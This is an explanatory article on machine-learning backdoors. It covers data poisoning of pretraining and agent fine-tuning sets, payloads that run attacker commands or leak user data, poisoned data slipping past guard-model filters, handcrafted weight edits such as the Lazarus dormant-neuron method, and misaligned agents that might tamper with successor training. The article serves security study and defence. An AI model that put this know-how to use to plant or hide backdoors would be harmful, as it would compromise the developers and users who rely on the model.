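# Model backdoors and persistent adversarial embeddings: how they are planted in machine-learning pipelines, and what verification, drift detection and rollback can find

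## What a model backdoor is and where in a pipeline it can be installed

A model backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning system and that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. This condition, called the trigger, can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a request, or some feature of the code that a programming assistant is editing. What the system does when the trigger is present is called the payload, such as giving a wrong label or writing code with a security hole. Without the trigger the system works normally, so tests that do not include it will not reveal the backdoor.

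### Weights, training and embeddings

A model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The model takes in an image or a sentence as numbers, applies layers of arithmetic using the weights, and outputs a label or a probability for each possible next word.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training sets them: a program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output lies from the desired one (the "loss"), and adjusts the weights to shrink the total. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

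L(f_θ(x₁), z₁) + L(f_θ(x₂), z₂) + … + L(f_θ(x_S), z_S),

where the x's are the training inputs, the z's are the right answers and L is the loss. An attacker who slips a few examples into the data adds a few terms to this sum, and the program works to lower them along with all the others. This is poisoning in its simplest form.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Training from scratch is expensive, so most organisations fine-tune somebody else's model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a typical sequence for language models: pre-training on huge amounts of low-quality internet text, then fine-tuning on a small number of ideal answers, then reinforcement learning guided by people's comparisons between answers. Several organisations often share the work of building and deploying one system. During training, developers save checkpoints,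 which are files containing a copy of the weights at one moment, and anyone who can write to those files can change the model.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a text or an image. A language model contains a table of embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word. Search systems also compute embeddings for whole passages and store them in a vector index. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds those passages to the model's input.

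### A formal definition, and how to measure a backdoor

Let f be the honest system and f′ the altered one, and let P(x) equal 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. A perfect backdoor satisfies two conditions:

- f′(x) = f(x) whenever P(x) = 0
- f′(x) = the payload, which differs from f(x), whenever P(x) = 1

A model that writes text can answer the same question in different ways, so instead of requiring exact equality, one compares how often each kind of answer appears. Also, f must represent the whole deployed system, including stored documents, because an attacker can change what the system does without touching the model's weights.

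*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a looser first condition in its definition. The attacker only has to return a model that reaches the customer's chosen accuracy on the customer's private test data. This condition is much easier to satisfy, because two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many inputs. It is also the check that a customer is likely to run.

Suppose a model gets 9,950 of 10,000 ordinary inputs right both before and after an attack. A tester then adds the trigger to 200 inputs that the clean model handles correctly, and the attacked model produces the payload on 198 of them. The attack success rate (ASR) is 198/200, or 99%. If the attacked model also produced the payload on 2 of the 10,000 ordinary inputs, the false trigger rate would be 0.02%, well below the sampling error of about 0.07 percentage points on the model's 99.5% accuracy.

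A defender normally can't do the second half of this test because they don't have the trigger, and ordinary traffic is unlikely to contain it. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a random test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them.

Some planted behaviour falls outside the definition. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish basic backdoors from "secret loyalties", in which a model advances the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. They also distinguish sabotage, which only makes a model worse and is fairly easy to catch with performance tests. They consider secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat but think basic backdoors are already technically feasible.

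### BadNets

NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack, though another team published a similar idea at about the same time, with triggers blended into the training images. In the BadNets scenario, a customer pays a cloud firm to train a network or downloads one that is already trained. An attacker who could redesign the network could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the answer. But the customer usually sets the design, so the attacker must find weights that make the ordinary network handle normal inputs correctly and give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears.

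Poisoning the training data was enough to install a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took random training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added copies with a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner. They gave the copies wrong labels and retrained the network. In the version that labeled each marked digit as the next digit up, the network misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the altered copies, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of marked digits.

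The next experiment used a detector for US road signs, with a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detectors classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, depending on the trigger, against 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped further, from 88.3% without a backdoor to 82.9% when the trigger was the yellow square and 76.3% when it was the bomb. A customer who compared each class with a detector without a backdoor would have had reason for suspicion, but most customers in this scenario have no such detector.

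The backdoor also survived retraining on Swedish signs, though it weakened. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs bearing the trigger, while a network retrained from a clean one fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, in which the researchers found the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20. This also lowered accuracy on clean signs somewhat.

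### Installation as a step in an attack

Security engineers often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a term from military targeting. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, sets out the best-known version. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), builds a malicious file (weaponization), sends it (delivery) and gets it to run (exploitation). The attacker then leaves a remote-access program on the machine to keep a presence there (installation), directs the machine remotely (command and control) and carries out the intended theft or damage.

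The chain was meant to encourage defenders, because an attacker needs every step and blocking any one of them stops the attempt. This is only partly reassuring for model backdoors, since several steps can happen where the defender has no sensors. Someone who poisons a public web page, for example, has completed the delivery step months before a developer collects the page. A backdoor also doesn't need a control channel if the trigger can serve the same purpose.

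*Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain* (Nguyen, 2017) applies the seven kill-chain steps to the classifiers that security teams use to detect hostile traffic. In its illustration of the installation step, pictures of cats stand for normal traffic and pictures of lionesses for attacks. The attacker plans a series of inputs that the deployed model scores near 50%, submits them often enough that analysts retune the model to let them through, and then goes a little further. Nguyen describes this last step but does not measure it. "Installation" is a fair word because the change would last, but this is poisoning without a backdoor, since there is no trigger and the model becomes more lenient towards everyone's borderline traffic.

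NVIDIA's later *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. "Persist" replaces installation but covers different things. NVIDIA lists session history, user memories, shared databases and an agent's plans as places where an attack can persist, and puts the poisoning of training data under "poison". A team that inspected only the places listed under "persist" would never check the weights. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques that the non-profit still updates, defines persistence more broadly, to include leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model. Installation in this broader sense is any lasting change to the model or its pipeline that gives the attacker a continuing foothold.

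### Lasting installation and one-off attacks

Two better-known attacks, adversarial examples and prompt injections, leave the model unchanged. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause a model that has not been tampered with to produce a wrong output. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, such as a web page the model was asked to summarise, that a language model treats as an instruction. Both attacks act through the input, so their effect ends when that input is removed.

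Gu and colleagues described adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if such bugs were fixed, because the purpose of a neural network is to treat inputs with particular properties in a special way. The attacker can also choose a backdoor's trigger, whereas an adversarial example has to exploit a weakness the model already has. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data, since someone must plant the behaviour and later present the trigger. But the attacker may not need to present the trigger personally. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that writes flawed code whenever it sees comment conventions typical of American software, so the victims supply the trigger themselves.

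Prompt injection can persist if the injected text is stored. Otherwise, the attacker has to inject it again for every interaction, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). They distinguish between text in a document or mailbox, which enters a conversation only if a search retrieves it, and text in an assistant's long-term memory, which enters every later conversation. Of the 36 studies and incidents they collected, none of the three from 2023 involved persistence. Five of the twelve from 2024 did, as did twelve of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026, though one of those twelve lasted only for a session. They selected prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the collection is better evidence of what has become possible than of how often it happens.

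"Persistent adversarial embedding" is not a settled term. Here it means an embedding that an attacker has chosen and that stays stored in the system, where it keeps influencing the system after restarts or updates. It may be in the model's own table of word embeddings, or in a vector index or memory that the model reads. The temporary embeddings a model computes while processing an input don't count, even if the input is hostile. A stored embedding can act as a backdoor if the system uses it only for certain words or questions.

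### Who can write where

A company building a customer-service assistant might download an open model, fine-tune it, compress it, run it on rented servers and connect it to an index of the company's manuals. Each step leaves stored data that different people can modify.

| Point in the pipeline | What stays there | Who can write from outside | Who can write from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Texts, images, labels | Authors of public pages, code and datasets; hired labellers | Data and fine-tuning teams |
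| Training code | Scripts, settings, libraries | Maintainers of imported libraries; an outside training firm | Engineers |
| Checkpoint | The weights | Uploader of the base model | Staff with access to model storage |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights, loaded on top of the base model | Uploader of the adapter | Fine-tuning team |
| File and configuration | Loading code, tokenizer data, chat template | Uploader of the package | Release engineers |
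| Conversion | Weights in a new format or with fewer bits | Publishers of converted copies; authors of the tool | Deployment engineers |
| Serving | Container image, inference software, standing instructions | Publishers of the image or software | Operations staff |
| Index and memory | Documents, embeddings, saved notes | Anyone whose text the system takes in | Application staff and users |

An outside data contributor needs no access to the developer but has little control over the result. Banerjee and Aarne call pre-training poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't know whether the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Such poisoning has worked at least once outside a laboratory. In 2025, by their account, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator left text in public code repositories that went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek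 R1, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. The data for later training stages is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. Products that learn from users' ratings are an exception, since a group of users could vote up the answers it wants the model to give.

A model uploader has far more control, because they supply the weights and every file that comes with them, and can test the backdoor before publishing. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular collection of ready-made models in 2017, they noted that an attacker could edit its wiki to link to a different file. The wiki listed no checksum, a short code for checking that a download is the intended file, for 22 entries. One popular model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch.

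The uploader may not need to change the weights. MITRE counts the chat template (the pattern that wraps each message before the model reads it), tokenizer data (which governs how the software cuts text into pieces) and configuration files among unsafe artifacts. These can change a model's behaviour through intended software features, without exploiting a bug. Conversion also lets another person or tool change the model late in the process. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, alters their values slightly, so the file that runs may not be the one the developer tested.

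Insiders and intruders can reach the middle of the pipeline, which outsiders cannot reach directly. An intruder with a stolen account has its owner's access, which MITRE notes can include write access to models in development or production. MITRE also describes attackers overwriting a container image, the package from which servers start the software, under its existing name, so that automated systems fetch the attacker's version. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a similar swap of the model's weights. They give other direct tampering with weights a lower priority because it leaves clear traces, but their examples are crude damage, such as zeroed or randomly disturbed weights, and the same reasoning may not apply to a small edit that plants one behaviour.

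They rate nation-states the most likely attackers, because states have strong strategic motives, large resources and a record of similar operations against other critical technologies. States can also recruit insiders as well as break in. They also worry about senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and about misaligned AI agents that tamper with the training of their successors. They thought the models of early 2026 lacked the ability to do this, but AI agents already write code at the companies that train these models, so they have some of the access they would need.

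Outsiders can also add content at the far end of the pipeline. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry covers documents that an attacker places where a search system will index them, sometimes written to surface for a particular question. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry covers instructions that an attacker gets an agent to save in its memory. A stranger who emails somebody with an AI mail assistant may therefore leave text in that system's storage without a password or any contact with whoever trained the model.

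## Planting a backdoor through training data

Suppose an attacker takes some ordinary inputs x, adds a trigger t to each (written x ⊕ t) and pairs them with the payload p. The loss that training minimises then has two parts:

total loss(θ) = [sum of L(f_θ(x), z) over the clean examples] + [sum of L(f_θ(x ⊕ t), p) over the poisoned examples]

A model that ignores the trigger t does well only on the clean part of the training data. A model that gives the payload when t is present and answers normally otherwise does well on both the clean and poisoned parts. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this learned behavior a "conditional instruction".

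Learning this rule has almost no effect on the model's performance on clean data, because clean examples don't contain the trigger and their loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to it. If a training set has 10,000 clean examples with an average loss of 0.10 and 50 poisoned ones with a loss of 5 each, the clean examples add 1,000 to the total loss and the poisoned ones add 250. Learning the rule removes nearly all of the 250, so it lowers the total unless it raises the average clean loss by about a quarter. The actual harm to clean performance can be far smaller than that. In the digit experiment by Gu and colleagues, accuracy on clean digits did not fall.

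The argument is weaker if the trigger is common in clean data, since every clean example containing it trains the model to give the normal answer. Attackers can also use such examples to make a trigger more precise. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration for the security company AISLE, Mada fine-tuned five open models to repair security bugs and to add a harmless marker line if the code belonged to the Linux kernel. Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the marker and another 787 showed the same kinds of bug in other C projects and operating systems, without the marker. Each model then added the marker in all 613 kernel tests, most of them on files absent from training, and in none of the 328 other tests. With 328 tests, the actual rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 1%. The trigger is the identity of the codebase,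 so a defender has no odd string to search for.

### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the earlier assumption that poisoning a model in pretraining requires a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens (words or pieces of words), to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

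The attack's success was measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to produce a working backdoor.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per weight, which gives these shares:

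- 600 million weights: 420,000 of 12 billion tokens, or 0.0035%
- 13 billion weights: 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The split loss suggests this is because extra clean documents add terms that hardly oppose the rule. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples made little difference to the ASR for a given number of poisoned ones. But when they continued pretraining another backdoored model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

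The 250-document figure may not apply to more complex payloads or to models larger than 13 billion weights, the largest the team trained. They chose gibberish, a simple payload, partly because they could measure it in a model that had only been through pretraining. They left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and they did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

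### Harmful commands in a finished agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training and tried a more dangerous payload. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer by issuing commands. This training used example answers, comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that fetches and runs a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker can replace the program at any time without touching the model again.

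One trigger tested was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own request might supply. The finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload on 92.7% of prompts with the path trigger and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string.

These percentages count a prompt as a success if the payload appears at least once in 32 attempts. An attacker may well get that many chances, but the percentages are a weaker guide to any single attempt. A score of 92.7% is compatible with an average single-attempt rate as low as 8%, and a score of 10.5% with a rate as low as 0.35%.

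The clean training did very little to remove the backdoor. With the path trigger, the score was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The payload never appeared on a standard set of shell tasks, and it appeared in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from their own test prompts. Models trained without poison never produced it. Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor either, since after pretraining the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

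Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary technical prose led to the 92.7% score, while sample conversations showing the behaviour reached only 3.2% with the same trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model something like a fact, which nothing in later training corrects, while clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern learned from conversations.

These results don't show that 250 documents can plant a harmful command. At 0.1%, the poison was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250-document attack. Hu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. At that rate the payload appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This was a single training run with the rare-string trigger,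 and a run with 20 times as much poison scored 0.8%, so the noise is about as large as the effect. The path trigger might do better, but they did not test it at these lower rates.

### Getting poison into a pretraining set

An outsider also has to get the documents past the developer's crawler and filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in website comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then inserted test comments into saved copies of the pages and ran these through the tools behind an open training set. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages containing them passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three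 gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comment section. The estimated success rate may be too high for sites with bot protection, and rates could be quite different for companies with their own crawlers and filters.

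Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. So rewriting might well stop the documents in the 250-document experiment, but it seems less likely to stop documents that state a rule in plain prose.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text favouring one company over a rival, without any trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model (65 million weights) chose the favoured company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model, and clean fine-tuning cut this gap to 7.4 points. For the largest model (1.3 billion weights), the gap fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. Larger models therefore kept less of the poison's effect. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, the backdoor's success rate after clean training rose with model size,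 from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% with the path trigger. The two studies differ in too many ways for us to say why their trends are opposite. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may correct a general preference but not affect a behaviour that needs a trigger. We can infer little from either trend about models hundreds of times larger.

### Three routes into an agent's fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and agent developers often fill them with traces, which are recordings of what another agent saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to exploit this. Their payload was a tool call that sends private user information to the attacker. In one set of tasks, an agent served retail or airline customers through software tools, and in the other it browsed websites.

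In the first route, the attacker supplies poisoned traces directly. With 4,000 clean retail traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect and 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. On the web tasks, with about 45,000 clean examples, the backdoor first appeared at 225 poisoned examples, and 454 gave a success rate of 99%. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data. Because the success rate rose so steeply between 80 and 100 poisoned traces, a small test that shows no effect is poor evidence that slightly more poison would be harmless.

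The trigger's wording mattered a lot here too. With 5% of the training data poisoned on the web tasks, a trigger of meaningful text reached 98.2%, while a random-looking string of the same length reached 8.4%. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' comparison of file paths and rare symbols, although those two triggers also appeared in different places. Strange strings seem to be harder for models to learn, though they are the easiest triggers to search for.

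The second route starts from a base model that already has a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on the customer-service tasks and 100% of the time on the web tasks. Microsoft notes that safety training also failed to remove planted backdoors in earlier work by Anthropic.

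In the third route, the attacker needs no access to the dataset or the model. Many developers let a strong "teacher" agent explore websites and tools, then train a cheaper "student" on recordings of what the teacher did. An attacker who controls one of those pages or tools can put a prompt injection there. If the teacher follows the injection, the recording of that mistake becomes a training example for the student. The effect ends up in the student's weights, so deleting the injection doesn't remove it, whereas a poisoned entry in a search index stops having an effect once someone deletes it.

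This worked with poison in 5% of the customer-service traces and 2.3% of the web traces. The web traces also had to pass two rounds of checks by language models. Training raised the student's rate of obeying the same injection from 17% to 100% on the customer-service tasks and from 41% to 92% on the web tasks. The trigger already worked part of the time before training because it contains the attacker's instructions. This is therefore a less clear-cut backdoor than the first two, and may be better described as a greater weakness to one particular prompt injection. It would still be hard to spot from task scores, since fine-tuning on the poisoned traces also raised the customer-service agent's success rate from 23% to 44%.

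Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Did this happen to DeepSeek?

Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity attacks are "already happening in the wild" and give the DeepSeek R1 case as their example. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), a post that Figueroa co-wrote with Pliny the Liberator, who planted the text. Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks (prompts for getting around safety rules) for more than 25 models. Months later, reportedly without a live internet connection, R1 gave unrestricted answers to a request that mentioned Pliny by name and asked it to throw off its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had trained on the repository.

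They inferred this from R1's behaviour. The post doesn't identify the repository in DeepSeek's training data. It also doesn't report how often the request worked or whether it worked without Pliny's name.

Their argument depends on web search having been off. In a closely related case, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics and said the attack used the model's search tool to fetch text planted online. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, who classed that attack as indirect prompt injection but said it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the repository. If search was off for R1, training is the most natural explanation for R1's information about Pliny.

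Even so, it may not have been a backdoor. The request asked for unrestricted answers, and unpoisoned models sometimes comply with such requests. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from news and social media and answered accordingly. To show a backdoor, the same request should fail when another name replaces Pliny's, and fail on a similar model trained without the repository. The case is plausible evidence that one person's public text weakened a commercial model's safeguards, but it doesn't support Banerjee and Aarne's stronger statement that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1.

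### What data filters catch and miss

Filters are good at finding poisoned examples that look unusual. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was an invented word. One compared word frequencies with those in normal data, and the other used a language model to judge the examples. Both caught every poisoned example.

The same kinds of filter failed on the team's own poisoned data, which consisted of short, ordinary-looking answers with no detectable reference to their target. Training on these answers made models more likely to name, for example, Catholicism as their favourite religion. No filter caught more than 6% of the examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack, and the filters flagged clean data about as often. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced how often GPT-4.1 named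 Catholicism from 64% to 44%.

A practical weakness of the attack is that an attacker would need to supply much of the dataset, as a data vendor might. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, so 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The main experiments used only poisoned data, and a version with a trigger used half. The dependence on percentage also limits the finding by Souly and colleagues that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough. Their finding may depend on a trigger that keeps the poisoned behaviour separate from everything the clean data teaches.

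Filters also do badly when poison is rare. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and tested several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on the mixture. Most configurations found none of the poison, and the best missed more than half. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned traces through four "guard" models, which companies sell or publish to detect harmful content. Each cell shows the share of poisoned examples caught, then the share of clean examples wrongly flagged.

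| Guard model | Poisoned traces, web | Poisoned traces, retail | Poisoned environment, web | Poisoned environment, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

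GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean retail data because normal customer service involves addresses and card numbers. A tool call that sends customer data somewhere is harmful only in context, so a filter that checks for generally harmful content can easily miss it. The one good result was AprielGuard's, which caught 69.3% of the poisoned web traces that contained an actual prompt injection. At that rate, more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would remain. Direct poisoning began to work at 225 examples and was nearly certain to succeed at 454, so this filter might have weakened the attack considerably.

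Other filters examine each example's effect on the model instead of its text. *GradSentry* (2026) computes the change that each fine-tuning example would make to the model's output layer and removes examples whose changes have an unusual mathematical structure. It aims to avoid a problem with older methods, which compare examples with one another and become unreliable when poisoned examples are very rare. Draganov and colleagues tested their attack against four older methods that look for clusters or outliers among the examples' embeddings, and it survived all four.

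A filter for pretraining data has to catch nearly all poisoned documents. If 250 are enough to plant a backdoor and 2,500 reach the filter, catching 90% still leaves 250. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest using a text's origin as well as its content. Developers could strip comments from pages or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare snapshots of a page to find text that strangers added later. These checks could remove poison that reads like normal prose, but they would also discard a lot of harmless writing and would not stop an attacker who owns the website.

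## Planting a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model

An attacker who can change a checkpoint can work out which weights would produce the backdoor behaviour and write them in directly. This requires little or no training and no access to the original training data. Poisoning, by contrast, relies on training to create the backdoor, and the model may not learn the rule the attacker intended.

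### Image classifiers and stored facts

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, challenged the assumption that a backdoor requires poisoning. A single neuron can act as a logical "and", "or" or "not", so in principle an attacker can build any rule out of neurons. It is harder to do this inside a trained network without breaking it. Hong and colleagues switched off neurons one at a time and used about 100 images to find those whose removal didn't reduce accuracy. From these they chose the neurons that responded most differently to images with and without the trigger, and changed the weights leading into them until the two sets of responses hardly overlapped. They then strengthened the connections from those neurons to the attacker's label.

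Across four image datasets and four network designs, the attack success rate was at least 96% and accuracy fell by less than 3%. The attacker needed a copy of the model, a few similar images, and enough expertise to rework each network by hand.

For language models, the technique came from research on correcting facts. A layer of the model multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W. A "rank-one" edit replaces W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors (lists of numbers), which gives

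(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u.

The product v·h is large only when h points in a similar direction to v. An editor can therefore choose v to match the model's internal representation of some subject and u to push the model towards a new answer. The model's outputs for most other inputs will barely change.

In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, Mithril Security used such an edit to make the open model GPT-J-6B state a chosen falsehood, then uploaded the edited model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard benchmarks, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues recount in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). The trigger was a question about the subject of the falsehood.

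*BadEdit* (2024) used model editing to plant more conventional backdoors, linking a trigger to a target output with a small set of poisoned examples. People still had to choose which layers to edit and which formula to use. According to Zeng and colleagues, edits of this kind also lose exact control over the wording as the target text gets longer. This is a serious drawback for attacking an agent, because a command with one wrong character usually fails.

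### How an idle neuron becomes a switch

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft developed Lazarus, a method that makes a model output a payload word for word by assigning one neuron to each of the payload's tokens. It edits only the last feed-forward layer. By that point the model has already combined information from the whole text, and a change affects the choice of the next token almost directly.

Let h be the vector that represents the text so far as it enters this layer. Each neuron has three vectors of its own, called gate, up and down. Its activation is

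a(h) = silu(gate·h) × (up·h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the neuron adds a(h) × down to the running total from which the model computes its next token. The down vector is fixed, so the text determines how strongly the neuron pushes but not which tokens it pushes towards.

The silu function lets the neuron work as a switch. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. For example, silu(8) is about 8, while silu(−8) is about −0.003. In the basic Lazarus construction, the gate and up vectors are identical. If their product with h is 8, the activation is about 64, and if it is −8, the activation is about 0.02. The attacker looks for a gate vector that gives a positive product when the trigger is present and a negative one otherwise, and points the down vector towards the token the payload needs.

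Most neurons do something useful, and overwriting one of those would damage the model. Lazarus therefore uses dormant neurons, which the attacker can switch off with almost no effect on the model's predictions. These were easy to find. In two of the three models tested, Zeng and colleagues could switch off 128 neurons in the last layer at once and hardly change the output. But a neuron can look dormant because the model didn't use it on the test texts, so the attacker has to test neurons on varied texts.

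Because the down vector is fixed, each neuron can promote only one token reliably. Once the model writes the first token of the payload, that token becomes part of the text and h changes. The second neuron responds to the trigger followed by the first token, the third to the trigger followed by the first two, and so on. A payload of P tokens therefore needs about P neurons.

Zeng and colleagues prove that P neurons are enough if the P internal states are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and each token can be made the model's top choice. Their proof that fewer than P are not enough needs a stronger assumption, which would fail if the unedited model already produced some of the tokens.

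The limit on length offers little protection, since a short command can fetch a longer program, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The harm then depends on the agent's permissions.

### What the Lazarus edits achieved

Zeng and colleagues tested Lazarus on recordings of agents doing terminal and coding tasks. The payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. In the results below, the trigger was an ordinary string, such as "yml", that appeared in a tool's output or in the agent's own text.

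| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used to fit the edit | ASR | False trigger rate | KL divergence without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

The last column shows how much the edit changed the model's ordinary behaviour, measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token t the probability p(t) and the edited model gives it q(t), the KL divergence is the sum of p(t) × ln(p(t)/q(t)) over all tokens. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the original gives two possible tokens 90% and 10%, an edited model that gives them 88% and 12% has a KL divergence of about 0.002, and one that gives them 83% and 17% has about 0.02. These values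 are close to the two Nemotron results.

Harmless differences can be larger than this. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Tanveer fine-tuned two copies of the small model GPT-2 with identical settings but different random seeds, and the KL divergence between them averaged 0.057. The comparison is rough because the model and prompts were different. An average can also hide large changes in a few places, and these averages come from text without the trigger.

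The attacker needed more than the 23 examples, seven of which contained the trigger. Zeng and colleagues had already chosen the seven neurons using the full set of trigger-free training examples, and they chose the settings for each run using a separate validation set. To reach the low KL values, they also ran 500 steps of ordinary gradient training, restricted to the 21 vectors belonging to those neurons. Lazarus depends on this limited training for its stealth. A version calculated without it, on Nemotron with the same kind of trigger, had a KL divergence of 2.82, which would be hard to miss.

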